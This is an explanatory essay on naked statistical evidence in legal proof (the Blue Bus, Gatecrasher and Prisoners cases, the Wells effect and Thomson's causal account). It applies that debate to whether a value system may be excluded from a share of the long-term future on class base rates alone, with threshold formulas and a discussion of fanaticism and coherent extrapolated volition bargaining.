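# Naked statistical evidence and excluding value systems by reference class

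## The blue bus, the gatecrasher and the question about value systems

Naked statistical evidence against a party consists only of the base rate of a class to which the party belongs. This class is the reference class, and its base rate is the proportion of its members that have the feature in question, such as the proportion of a town's buses that one company runs or the proportion of a crowd that broke a rule. Lawyers contrast naked statistical evidence with individualized evidence, which bears on the party's own conduct or character and usually takes the form of testimony, physical traces or records. American courts mostly refuse to hold a defendant liable on a base rate alone, even when the rate is higher than the probability the law seems to require.

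Anyone deciding which value systems should help shape the long-term future faces a similar problem. A value system is a group's or agent's set of final aims, with rules for pursuing them. Suppose that most value systems of some type lead to severe suffering. Is that reason enough to exclude a particular system of that type, or should a decision-maker first have evidence about that system? Legal scholars and philosophers have debated the courtroom version of this question since the early 1970s, mostly through three short imaginary cases, one of which began as a real lawsuit.

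### Smith v. Rapid Transit

At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came toward her at about forty miles an hour and forced her to the right, into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair." She sued Rapid Transit, Inc. Her only evidence that the bus was Rapid Transit's was that no other company had a franchise for a bus line on Main Street, and that the company's timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a thirty-minute trip along that street. Smith was driving toward Winthrop Highlands, so the scheduled bus fitted both the time and the direction.

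The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, so the jury never weighed the evidence, and the state's Supreme Judicial Court upheld the ruling. Writing for the court in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, Spalding (1945) pointed out that a sole franchise did not keep private or chartered buses off the street. At most, "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favor" the claim that the bus was the defendant's, and this was not enough. A plaintiff in a civil suit must prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, which the court read as requiring "actual belief" in the mind of the tribunal, even if doubts linger. Spalding took this test and two illustrations from an earlier Massachusetts decision. A court may not find that an undescribed car of this year's make is colored just because colored cars of this year's make outnumber black ones. Nor may it infer that a particular man died of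 something other than cancer just because only a minority of men die of cancer.

Spalding's "perhaps" and "somewhat" suggest a barely better than even chance that the bus belonged to Rapid Transit. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft book chapter on the case, puts the chance considerably higher, because nobody claimed that private or chartered buses accounted for anything like half the risk. But nobody had counted the buses on Main Street at one in the morning either. *Smith* can therefore be read as a refusal to rest a verdict on probability or as doubt that the probability was very high.

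### The three cases

*Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) removed that doubt by supplying a number. In Tribe's version, known as the Blue Bus case, a blue bus negligently runs the plaintiff down, the only issue is whose bus it was, and the plaintiff can prove that the defendant operates four-fifths of all the blue buses in town. In the actual lawsuit, Betty Smith never mentioned a color and, as Tribe noted, no one presented any statistics. Later writers have changed the proportion, and some have dropped the colors or added a rival red company.

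Tribe explained what a probability of four-fifths means for a single accident. Someone who knows only the defendant's share of the buses should be as willing to bet that the bus was the defendant's as to bet on drawing a "True" card from a shuffled deck of a hundred, eighty of which are marked "True." Tribe nevertheless thought that the plaintiff should lose, even if the figure were ninety-nine percent, unless there was a satisfactory explanation of why the plaintiff had brought no better evidence. On this view, *Smith* makes good sense as a demand for some individualized proof but, at least if the aim is to minimize errors, makes no sense as a demand for a few more percentage points.

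The next case, the Gatecrasher, comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), he imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid for admission. The organizers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify about whether a given spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is .501. If the balance of probability is all that matters, the organizers can recover the price of admission from A, which Cohen found "manifestly unjust." They also have the same evidence against everybody else in the stands, so they might collect 1,000 admissions while agreeing that 499 people had already paid.

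When the probability is only .501, a reader could attribute the discomfort to the closeness of the odds. The third case, the Prisoners, rules out that explanation. It comes from the law professor Charles Nesson, and Shaviro (1989), in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, reports it with its early numbers. Of twenty-five prisoners in an enclosed yard, twenty-four join in murdering a guard while the twenty-fifth hides in a shed, and nobody can tell which prisoner hid. If the prosecutor picks a prisoner at random, the probability that he is guilty is 96 percent. Philosophers now usually tell the story with a hundred prisoners and ninety-nine attackers, and adding more attackers can raise the probability as close to 100 percent as one likes. Most people still hesitate to convict. Nesson shared that hesitation, at least about inferences of this general kind. In *Reasonable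 Doubt and Permissive Inferences*, Nesson (1979) held that the idea of reasonable doubt rules out an "unassisted leap from aggregate likelihood to a conclusion of guilt" in a specific case.

Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, objected to these test cases on the ground that a court asks whether a defendant did a particular act, never whether the defendant has done some wrong or other. There were 501 separate fraudulent entries at the rodeo, and the chance that a given spectator made any particular one of them is 1 in 1,000. Likewise, if a prosecutor charges a randomly chosen prisoner with inflicting one particular knife wound, the probability of guilt is 1 in 100, not 99 in 100. This objection is strong against a charge of fraud or stabbing, but it seems weaker against the Gatecrasher as Cohen wrote it, where the organizers sue for the admission money.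 There the only question is whether A paid, and the probability that A did not is still .501. Schauer exempted the Blue Bus, where one particular bus caused one particular accident and only its owner is in doubt.

### Standards of proof and the proof paradox

The three cases are puzzling in light of the law's standards of proof. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (Ross, 2024) defines a standard of proof as a rule for determining when the evidence is strong enough for a positive judgment, such as a finding of guilt. In criminal trials in the English-speaking world, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil suits, where compensation rather than prison is usually at stake, the claimant need only prove the case on the balance of probabilities. This is the British name for the preponderance of the evidence, and it is often explained as "more likely than not." Ross illustrates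 the difference with a sometimes unreliable friend who has promised to turn up for a beer at seven. It may be more likely than not that the friend will come, and still reasonable to doubt it.

Some theorists attach numbers to standards of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the usual ones as above .5 for the civil standard, about .95 for the criminal standard, and .75 to .8 for "clear and convincing evidence," an intermediate standard that some courts apply to weighty civil questions such as whether to commit a person to a hospital against their will.

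The reasoning behind such numbers is short. A court can make two kinds of mistake: it can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. Let P be the probability of guilt given the evidence. The expected cost of convicting is the cost of a false conviction multiplied by (1 − P), and the expected cost of acquitting is the cost of a false acquittal multiplied by P. Convicting has the lower expected cost when

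P / (1 − P) > cost of a false conviction / cost of a false acquittal.

If a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, P must exceed .9. In a civil suit, mistakes in either direction may be about equally bad, in which case P need only exceed .5.

On this reading, the plaintiff in the Blue Bus has more than enough evidence, with a probability of 80 percent, and the rodeo organizers have just enough. The prosecutor in the Prisoners has a probability of 96 or 99 percent, which exceeds most thresholds proposed for the criminal standard. Yet the evidence seems insufficient in all three cases.

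Courts routinely accept a one-in-five chance of a mistake when the evidence comes from a witness, so caution alone doesn't explain their reluctance to accept the same chance when the evidence is statistical. Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, set out a standard pair of cases in which the two kinds of evidence give the same probability. In the first, a bus runs down Mrs. Brown, who is color-blind, on a street where the blue company owns 60 percent of the buses and the red company 40 percent, so the probability that the bus was blue is .6. In the second, each company owns half the buses, and Mrs. Brown, who now has fair eyesight and identifies either color correctly with a probability of .6, testifies that the bus was blue. Her testimony raises the probability of a blue bus from .5 to (.5 × .6) / (.5 × .6 + .5 × .4), which is .6, as in the first case.

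The probabilities and the risk of error are therefore the same in both cases. Many people are still more willing to award damages in the second case than in the first. This pattern is called the Wells effect, after the psychologist Gary Wells, who published studies of it in 1992. The proof paradox is that a bare statistic seems not to justify a verdict, while equally or less reliable testimony does. Most philosophers who write about the paradox have tried to show that the reluctance to rely on the statistic is sound. A minority think it is a mistake, including Shaviro, who attributed it to squeamishness about knowing the risk of error too exactly.

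Steele and Colyvan are wary of relying on these reactions, with some reason. A reader of the Blue Bus has to accept on trust both that the proportion of buses is as stated and that nobody can find out more, even though the timetable might show that no blue bus was running at that hour. A reader who quietly rejects either stipulation will balk at the verdict for reasons that have nothing to do with statistics as such. In the Prisoners, people may also be bothered by the unfairness of prosecuting one man out of a hundred when the evidence against each is identical. Steele and Colyvan report no strong intuition of their own against finding all hundred guilty, and they complain that researchers have done relatively little to test for such confounding influences. The paradox survives these doubts, since the practice of the courts needs explaining whatever readers feel about Mrs. Brown. But an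 argument that extends the reluctance to a new subject will need support beyond the reluctance itself.

### Value systems and shares of the future

There would be little need to judge value systems if everyone were going to end up with the same, correct values. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term future, gives reasons to doubt that this will happen. People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. The essay compares such people to travelers who set out from the same spot and are bound to be close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. For example, someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only the satisfaction of preferences matters both want to cure diseases.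 If they had the technology to pursue their final aims to the limit, the first might favor an undifferentiated state of bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would regard as a poor sort of life.

Forethought's preferred hope is that people who only partly agree, or only partly care about what is good overall, will reach a good future through trade or compromise. One natural compromise is to give each value system a share of the future, meaning control over some of the resources or decisions that will shape it. The people who hold those values would then use their share according to them.

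The next question is which value systems take part in the compromise. Some might use their share of resources to inflict suffering on a large scale, or might permit it as a means to something else, so a compromise that gave them resources would help cause that suffering. One proposal is to exclude such systems, which means denying them any share at all. Like a court, whoever decides on exclusions can err in two ways, by wrongful exclusion (shutting out a system that would have done no grave harm) or by wrongful inclusion (admitting one that goes on to do such harm).

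Because harmful value systems don't come labeled, excluding them raises questions about evidence as well as tolerance. A decision-maker may know little more about a system than its type and how systems of that type tend to turn out, which is a base rate. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* gives some reason to expect the legal cases to help, because it treats them as instances of the much more general practice of making decisions about a member of a class using a generalization that is sound for the class but not true of every member. Insurers do this with teenage male drivers, and some towns do it with pit bulls.

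### One hundred value systems

The running example in this section is a hypothetical set of 100 value systems of one type. Eighty of them lead to severe suffering when their holders gain power, and 20 do not. A decision-maker has to admit or exclude one of the 100 and knows nothing else about it.

The example stipulates both the figure of 80 and the decision-maker's ignorance. Any real doctrine has adherents, and usually texts and a history, so Steele and Colyvan's warning applies: a reader who feels that the decision-maker ought to investigate further is no longer thinking about this example. It also matters that 80 is a majority, so most members of the type do lead to the harm. By contrast, according to *A Ride on the Blue Bus*, many pit bulls, and probably most, are not dangerous at all, although the breed is more dangerous than other breeds.

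Several features carry over from the court cases. The probability that the system in question leads to severe suffering is .8, the same figure as in Tribe's Blue Bus, and it rests on class membership alone. It exceeds the numerical reading of the civil standard, reaches that of the intermediate one and falls short of .9 or .95, so the decision may depend heavily on which standard, if any, suits exclusion. The evidence is also the same against every member, as it was against every spectator at the rodeo. A rule that excludes one system on this ground therefore excludes all 100, 20 of them wrongly, while a rule that admits them all wrongly includes 80. Treating the example as a choice between rules also avoids the complication in the Prisoners, where one member was singled out.

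Other features may not carry over. The party in the example is a doctrine, and it is not clear that a doctrine can suffer an injustice. A spectator who paid and then loses in court has a complaint. If one of the 20 harmless systems loses its share, does anyone have the same kind of complaint? If so, is it the people who hold the system now, or those who would have lived under it?

Exclusion is also meant to prevent harm that lies mostly in the future, whereas the court must decide whether Spectator A climbed the fence in the past. Does the reluctance to rely on statistics apply only to findings of past guilt, or also to forecasts of risk? Schauer's worry about specification applies here too, because "severe suffering" names a kind of outcome rather than a particular act. Must the decision-maker be able to say what this system would do, and to whom, before counting the 80 against it?

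Finally, a value system's type may be causally linked to the harm. The aims that place the system in its type could be part of why its holders cause suffering, whereas owning four-fifths of the blue buses does not make any one bus more likely to run somebody down, and sitting in the stands does not lead people to climb fences. The aims could also be incidental, with the suffering due to war, poverty or the sort of person who seizes power. If the link is real, is membership of the type still a bare statistic, or is it already evidence about the system itself?

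## The case for excluding a value system on class statistics

The case for exclusion starts from the fact that refusing to act on the statistic about the hundred value systems is also a decision, because it means admitting the system in question. The probability that this system leads to severe suffering is .8, and the remaining question is whether that is high enough to exclude it.

### A threshold for exclusion

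Let p be the probability that the system causes grave harm if it gets a share of the future. Let L_ex be the loss from a wrongful exclusion and L_in the loss from a wrongful inclusion. The expected losses have the same form as a court's: (1 − p) × L_ex for exclusion and p × L_in for admission. Exclusion is the better choice when

(1 − p) × L_ex < p × L_in,

which rearranges to

p > L_ex / (L_ex + L_in).

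The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. For a criminal court, this maxim suggests a ratio of ten to one and a threshold of 10/11, or about .91.

The verdict on the hundred systems depends on the ratio of the two losses. If a wrongful exclusion is nine times as bad as a wrongful inclusion, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or .9, and the decision-maker should admit a system whose probability of harm is .8. If a wrongful inclusion is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to .1 and exclusion wins easily. The totals for all hundred systems, counting the smaller loss as one unit, show how far apart the options are:

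| | Exclude all 100 | Admit all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful exclusion nine times as bad | 20 × 9 = 180 | 80 × 1 = 80 |
| Wrongful inclusion nine times as bad | 20 × 1 = 20 | 80 × 9 = 720 |

If 80 percent of the systems in a class are harmful, excluding a system from that class and admitting it have the same expected loss when shutting out a harmless system is exactly four times as bad as letting in a harmful one. Someone who opposes exclusion on grounds of expected loss therefore has to hold that wrongful exclusion is worse than that.

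Under the rule, better evidence can still be worth seeking. In the second row of the table, excluding every system loses 20 units, all from the 20 harmless systems. Perfect knowledge of each system would prevent that loss, so it would be worth giving up to a fifth of a unit per system to get it. But if the decision-maker can learn nothing more within that limit, p is still .8, and the formula has no term for the kind of evidence that p came from. A critic who wants individualized evidence must therefore either deny that the base rate determines p or find a loss or a principle that the formula leaves out.

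Legal probabilism is the view that a standard of proof is a threshold of probability. According to Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, the philosophers Hedden and Colyvan (2019) defend a probabilistic standard against the idea that bare statistics are especially paradoxical for it. The law review article *Statistical Evidence* (2022) goes further and argues that statistical evidence alone should be enough for a criminal conviction as well as a civil ruling. But defending a probability threshold does not by itself justify relying on bare statistics. Ross points out in *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox* that a court could keep its threshold and add a separate rule that a bare statistic is inadmissible, or insufficient however high the number. The case for exclusion therefore also needs a reason to think such a rule would be arbitrary.

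### What testimony and fingerprints have in common with bus counts

One such reason is that individualized evidence also depends on what is usually true of a class. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* argues that the court in *Smith* was really worried about inferring a feature of one member from a feature of its class, not about numbers. People make this kind of inference constantly outside the courtroom.

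Courts also draw inferences about an individual from a class when they believe a witness. Someone with good eyesight says that the bus was blue, and the court infers that it was, because people with good eyesight usually get colors right. As Ross notes, one could assess an eyewitness statistically by comparing the witness with a reference class of people who testify. In the case of Mrs. Brown, whose testimony was right with a probability of .6, the philosophers stated the rate that a court would normally leave unstated.

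Forensic evidence has the same structure. Ross (2020), in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions*, quotes the legal scholars Cheng and Nunn as saying that "all forensic identification methods are probabilistic in nature." Fingerprint ridge patterns, like handwriting strokes or the scratches on a bullet, occur at some rate in the population, even when an examiner declares a unique match. Ross adds that it would be strange if such evidence could justify a conviction when an expert presents it as a judgment, but not when the expert attaches a number to it.

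The argument applies fairly easily to value systems. The decision-maker might read a system's founding text and find a passage calling for the death of unbelievers. Predicting future killing from that passage relies on how often groups with such passages act on them, and many don't. So although the passage looks like evidence about that particular system, reading it has moved the system into a smaller class with a different base rate.

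The argument establishes that all evidence works through generalizations. Its defenders sometimes want to conclude more, but some generalizations may still be better grounds for a verdict than others. A witness's report depends on what happened in the street, while the company's share of the buses does not, and critics of bare statistics have built several theories on differences of this kind. The argument does put some pressure on those critics to say exactly which evidence they object to. Ross finds no agreed definition of "merely statistical" evidence in the literature, and quotes Enoch and Spectre, two of the leading contributors, who may have to settle for knowing it when they see it. That might be enough in the bus case, but it would help much less in judging value systems, where much of the available knowledge is about types.

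### DNA matches and several statistics at once

Courts already rely on one kind of openly statistical evidence. When a forensic scientist compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's, the result is an estimate of the chance that an unrelated person would match by coincidence. In the Irish case *Wilson v DPP* (2017), which Ross cites, the expert put this chance at one in a thousand million. Usually there is other evidence, but sometimes there is none. In a "cold hit," the police have no suspect until the sample matches the profile of someone already on file for an unrelated reason. According to Ross, courts and legal scholars have been much more sympathetic to convictions in such cases than philosophers have, although the case law is not uniform.

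The chance that a matching person is innocent can be high even when the chance of a coincidental match is tiny. If the chance of a coincidental match is one in ten million and fifty million people could have left the sample, we would expect about five innocent people to match. A court with only the match as evidence would need to know the size of the pool of suspects, which is again a fact about a class.

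DNA evidence therefore counts against any rule that rejects evidence merely for being statistical. It offers less support for acting on a base rate of 80 percent. Several writers, including Cheng and Nunn, accept statistical evidence when the chance of error is minuscule but still reject it in the Blue Bus case. Statistics about a class of value systems are unlikely to reach odds of ten million to one.

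Ross tries to close this gap by combining ordinary statistics. In his second version of the Blue Bus, a blue company runs 75 percent of the buses on a route and a red company runs the rest. Investigators find fresh tire marks from the offending bus, and the tires are of a brand fitted to 90 percent of the blue company's buses and 5 percent of the red company's. In the third version, the police also find a hubcap on the road immediately after the crash. Its brand is fitted to 96 percent of the blue buses and 2 percent of the red ones.

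If the three statistics are independent, the odds multiply. The route alone gives odds of 3 to 1 that the bus was blue. The tire marks are eighteen times as likely to come from a blue bus as from a red one, which raises the odds to 54 to 1, or about 98 percent. The hubcap is forty-eight times as likely to come from a blue bus, which raises them to 2,592 to 1. Each statistic is still a rate in a class, yet Ross finds it hard to accept that the injured pedestrian should go without compensation. If a reader disagrees, more statistics of this kind can be added to the example until the odds are high enough to persuade them.

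Ross does the same with the Prisoners. In his version, all hundred escape after the killing. The police recapture one, and his DNA matches the main profile on a switchblade left at the scene, with a one in ten million chance of a random match. Because there are only a hundred suspects, a coincidental match is very unlikely. Ross thinks it hard to deny that a jury could convict.

Ross concludes that people's reluctance in the original cases can't be due to the evidence being statistical. He doesn't conclude that any bare majority is enough. His own explanation draws on the "story model" of legal fact-finding, a psychological account in which jurors reach verdicts by fitting the evidence into a narrative. A critic could reply that tire marks and hubcaps are traces of the accident, and so were never naked statistics. If so, the cases show that traces are good evidence even when an expert reports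 them as percentages, but the base rate each case starts with remains as doubtful as before.

Something similar could happen with value systems. Suppose that a second feature, such as a doctrine that dissenters deserve death, occurs in 60 percent of the 80 harmful systems and 20 percent of the 20 harmless ones. Then 52 systems have it, 48 of them harmful, so a system with the feature has a 48/52, or .92, probability of grave harm, which passes even the stricter threshold of .9. Excluding only these 52 would shut out four harmless systems instead of 20. The calculation assumes that someone has counted how often the feature occurs in each group. A third or fourth feature would add less than it seems to if the features tend to occur together. Certainty, hatred of outsiders and approval of violence probably do, and a decision-maker who treated them as independent would count much of the same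 evidence several times.

### Who pays when a court refuses

Discussions of unfairness to defendants tend to overlook that a court also leaves someone worse off when it refuses to act on statistics. Ross gives the example of British workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Typically, several employers had negligently exposed the same worker to asbestos dust over a career. Doctors believed at the time that a single fiber could cause the disease, so in theory one employer was responsible, but nobody could show which. Claimants ordinarily had to prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's negligence, so every claim was bound to fail. In a series of cases beginning with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, the courts made exceptions to the usual requirements of proof.

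Ross argues from such cases that a blanket refusal to rely on bare statistics can be a serious injustice to the people who have been harmed. In the example, those people would be the ones living under the 80 harmful systems, who have at least as much at stake as the adherents of the 20 harmless ones. The parallel is imperfect because all of the employers had been negligent, and only the link between their negligence and a particular illness was in doubt. A harmless value system would lose its share without any wrongdoing, which makes it more like the spectator who paid.

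### Wells's mock jurors

The standard evidence on why people resist statistics, despite the arguments for them, comes from the experiments behind the Wells effect. Wells asked participants to act as jurors in the case of a woman who had watched a bus kill her dog but could not identify the bus. One group learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80 percent of the traffic on the road and the Gray Bus Company for 20 percent. Another group learned that a weigh station attendant had recorded a blue bus on the road at about the right time, and that the attendant's records were wrong 20 percent of the time.

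Both groups put the probability that a blue bus had killed the dog at 80 percent on average. But only 8.2 percent of the traffic group found the company liable, compared with 67.1 percent of the attendant group, so a low estimate of the probability can't explain the gap.

Wells then tested two versions of tire-track evidence. In one, an official testified that the tracks at the scene matched 80 percent of the blue company's buses and 20 percent of the gray company's. In the other, the official believed that a blue bus was responsible, based on a matching technique that is correct 80 percent of the time. Participants again put the probability at about 80 percent in both versions, but they tended to find against the company only in the second. Wells attributed this to jurors wanting evidence whose truth depends on the fact in dispute. If a gray bus killed the dog, the official's belief is false,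 but the tracks still match 80 percent of the blue buses.

These results can be read as evidence of a bias. On that reading, the two kinds of evidence support the same conclusion equally well, so jurors who treat them differently are making a mistake, as Shaviro would expect. Follow-up experiments in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) fit this reading fairly well. In one version, the expert still believed that a blue bus was responsible but admitted under cross-examination that it could have been a gray one. Participants who found it easier to imagine a gray bus running over the dog were less likely to hold the blue company liable, although their estimates of the probability did not change. How easily someone can imagine an alternative seems a poor basis for deciding whether a company is liable.

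The rival interpretation is that the mock jurors noticed a real difference in the evidence. The blue company's share of the traffic would have been 80 percent whichever bus had killed the dog, while the attendant's record would probably have been different if a gray bus had done it. Philosophers call this dependence on the facts sensitivity, and some think that verdicts require it. The tire tracks are a problem for this interpretation. Only one in five gray buses could have left those tracks, so they would probably have looked different if a gray bus had killed the dog. The tracks were as sensitive as the official's 80 percent technique, but the participants were still reluctant to rely on them.

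Perhaps the jurors were applying a moral principle instead. In later experiments, participants who found for the company also tended to agree that it is unfair to blame a company without proof that its bus hit the dog. That would explain how jurors could understand the probability and still reach a verdict that doesn't follow it. It would not show that the principle is correct, or that it protects doctrines as well as companies. The experiments mostly weaken an appeal to intuition about value systems, because a person who feels uneasy about excluding one at 80 percent may be responding to a real defect in the evidence, or only to how easy it is to picture a harmless system.

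### Fanatics in joint reflection and trade

The arguments so far would apply equally to buses. Another argument applies only to shares of the future and concerns the size of L_in. A harmful value system might misuse its own share and might also spoil the process by which everyone else hopes to reach a good outcome.

Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, define fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them," and a readiness to use any means, including brutal violence. They consider what happens when people with such views take part in a "long reflection," a proposed period of careful deliberation before humanity does anything irreversible. The natural starting point is to include everyone, because a wide range of viewpoints makes it more likely that someone finds the best moral view, or that people converge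 on principles that survive scrutiny from many sides. If only a few people end up with the best view, they can still trade with the rest.

Althaus and colleagues argue that neither benefit extends easily to fanatics. People who are certain that they possess the truth see no need to reflect, and would rather lock in their values and silence dissent. Trade works best when the same resources can satisfy both sides' values. In an example the essay takes from Forethought, someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. Nazis and Jews could not make a similar deal, because the Nazis' aim requires that there be no Jews. Many fanatics also regard compromise as a betrayal of sacred values, and some have aims that no amount of resources would satisfy.

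Althaus and colleagues doubt that fanatics would generally change their minds if they learned more. A common proposal is to follow the preferences that people would have if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. But a fanatic may wish to be more devout and unwavering, so the resulting preferences could be as dangerous as the original ones.

If this is right, the loss from admitting a fanatical system includes part of what everyone else could have gained from reflection and trade. That lowers the threshold for exclusion, possibly by a lot. But the argument rests on what fanatics believe and how they bargain, and it doesn't help identify them. A system that belongs to a suspect class but is open to argument and willing to trade would cause none of these losses. So p matters more if the argument is right, but a class statistic is no better a measure of it.

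### How 1 percent could take everything

A numerical version of the danger to trade comes from a debate about advanced AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. He proposes that a superintelligent system should do what people would want if they knew more and had considered more arguments, to the extent that their wishes agree. One suggestion for handling disagreement is a kind of parliament in which delegates for all the people negotiate.

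Negotiators need to know what happens if they fail to agree. Under a random-dictator baseline, they bargain as though a lottery would then pick one delegate to decide everything. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with seeing why this baseline might be fatal, even though it looks fair because everybody has an equal chance.

Suppose that 1 percent of the population sincerely wants to create Hell for everyone else, and that the other 99 percent would create Heaven. Give Heaven a value of 1 to the majority, and an empty future a value of 0. Let Hell be a hundred times as bad as Heaven is good, which makes its value −100. For a member of the majority, the lottery is then worth

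.99 × 1 + .01 × (−100) = −.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing. The majority would therefore prefer to give the 1 percent control of all the resources, as long as the 1 percent agree not to build Hell and to leave the majority with an outcome worth at least 0. In Yudkowsky's words, the minority "can steal the entire future." The break-even point is when Hell is 99 times as bad as Heaven is good. For a minority of one in a thousand, it is 999 times, so even a very small group could have this power if the worst outcomes are bad enough.

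Cederborg's original version, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, is grimmer. His fanatics want to punish all heretics as severely as possible, but they would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates agree to the lesser punishment because they fear the maximum. The lesser punishment could still be horrific, since the scenario only requires that a clever AI could think of something far worse.

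The calculation makes a strong case against treating every value system as an equal party to this sort of bargain, but a weaker case for exclusion. Yudkowsky concluded that negotiations should not start from a random dictator, and Cederborg proposed disregarding preferences about a person unless they express concern for that person's well-being or the person agrees to have them counted. Either change would weaken the threat while leaving the 1 percent with a place in the parliament. The example also stipulates what the minority wants. In practice the decision-maker would have to find out, and excluding a whole class to catch the 1 percent might also exclude a great many people who don't share those wishes.

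### Ordinary value systems under a low threshold

A very large L_in makes the argument powerful, but it also leads the rule to exclude classes in which few systems are harmful. If a wrongful inclusion is nine times as bad as a wrongful exclusion, the threshold is .1, and the rule excludes a class in which 12 of every 100 systems lead to grave harm, along with the 88 harmless ones. If a wrongful inclusion is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, and the rule excludes a class with only two harmful systems in every 100.

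Few value systems would be sure to pass. Althaus and colleagues observe that almost any ideology, even a largely benevolent one, can develop fanatical variants, and that egalitarian ideals inspired many communists. They say that even effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible with which they sympathize, might risk becoming fanatical. They roughly estimate that 6 to 12 percent of people now count as fanatics. A threshold of 1 percent would exclude far more people than that, because it would rule out any tradition with a small chance of going badly wrong.

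A defender of the rule can answer part of this objection by asking where the lost share goes. Presumably the remaining systems get it, and they carry risks of their own. If a fraction q of them would also cause grave harm with it, exclusion has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_ex + q × L_in, and the rule becomes

p > (L_ex + q × L_in) / (L_ex + L_in).

If q is .05 and a wrongful inclusion is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful exclusion, the threshold rises from about .01 to about .06. As long as q is below 1, the threshold stays above q, so the rule never excludes a system that is no more dangerous than those that would receive its share. The system in the running example, at .8, is still far above the threshold.

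The formula also treats L_ex as fixed, but it probably isn't. Excluding one system out of thousands removes little variety, but each further exclusion makes it more likely that the best moral view has been excluded. Large groups with no prospect of a share would also have less reason to remain peaceful. Althaus and colleagues deny that fanatics "must be utterly disempowered at all cost," because such absolutism would risk conflict. Both effects raise the threshold as exclusions multiply, which suggests the rule is most defensible when it removes a few classes with very high base rates.

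It is still unclear whose estimates should go into the formula. Althaus and colleagues ask "what precisely counts as intolerable, and according to whom?" and don't claim to have an answer. A religious zealot who considers unbelief the gravest harm could accept every step of the derivation, set p close to 1 for secular liberalism, and exclude it.

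## Why class statistics may fail to establish that a particular value system is harmful

The zealot who sets p close to 1 for secular liberalism has met the only condition in the threshold rule. Many philosophers think that a verdict needs something besides a high probability, and that a bare statistic cannot supply it, however high the probability. They disagree about what else is needed. Their proposals come from debates about trials, and each has a fairly clear implication for the Blue Bus case. The implications for value systems are less clear, mostly because a system's type may be connected to the harm.

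### Causal connection

*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) adapts Betty Smith's lawsuit into an example about cabs. Late at night, a weaving cab forces Mrs. Smith into a parked car. She can't see the cab's color, but Red Cab operated 60% of the cabs in town that night and Green Cab the rest, so the probability that the cab was red is .6. Thomson suspected that people find such a case lacking in evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the alleged fact.

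She described three such connections. The alleged fact may explain the evidence, as when a witness reports a red cab because the cab was red. The evidence may instead explain the alleged fact. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening and it had turned into a drunken brawl, this would help explain why a red cab ran Mrs. Smith off the road. Or one cause may explain both. If an obviously drunk driver had crashed a red cab into a parked car four blocks further on, his drunkenness would explain both crashes.

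In the Blue Bus case, the company's share of the buses has none of these connections to the accident, but other statistics can be connected to the event in dispute. Suppose a rejected job applicant alleges racial discrimination and shows that the racial composition of the employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. For Thomson, these statistics are individualized evidence, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the makeup of the workforce and the rejection. She could also accept that all evidence ultimately rests on generalizations. Statistics about witnesses may be what entitles a court to think that this witness saw red because the cab was red. They would then support a causal claim about the accident, which the bus count does not.

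A forecast about a value system can't have the first kind of connection, because future suffering has no witnesses yet. The other two remain possible. Suppose that systems belong to a type because they aim to rid the world of some group of people. That aim would help explain later killings, as the party would help explain the crash, so membership of the type would count as individualized evidence. If the type instead consisted of all systems that arose in a certain century, the rate of harm could be just as high without any such connection. Past killings by a system's own adherents would also count as individualized evidence if the same aims explain those killings and would explain new ones. Under the causal account, whether membership of a type counts as individualized evidence therefore depends heavily on how the decision-maker sorted the systems, which can't be inferred from the figure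 of 80 percent.

Thomson argued that a causal connection matters, even though it may not raise the probability, because it removes luck. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, and concludes that Bert will lose. Even if Bert does lose, Alfred didn't know that he would. Alice knows that the ticket seller tore up Bertha's stub before a drawing from the stubs, which guarantees that Bertha will lose. Thomson thought that jurors need something like Alice's guarantee. In another of her cases, Tice fires ninety-five pellets at a man and Simonson, acting independently, fires five. A single pellet kills him. If the jury convicts Tice of murder because there is a .95 probability that Tice fired that pellet, even a correct verdict is a matter of luck. Thomson sympathized with the view that imposing liability in this way is unjust.

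Thomson's demand for a guarantee is stricter than her examples suggest. A drunken party hardly guarantees that one of the drivers will cause an accident. A murderous aim may help explain a massacre without ensuring one, and in the running example 20 systems of the same type lead to no severe suffering. Thomson softened the requirement for civil cases, where the jury need only think it more probable than not that some available fact guarantees liability. But membership of the type seems to fail even this weaker requirement, because the 80 systems that lead to severe suffering and the 20 that don't all belong to the type, so something else must explain the difference.

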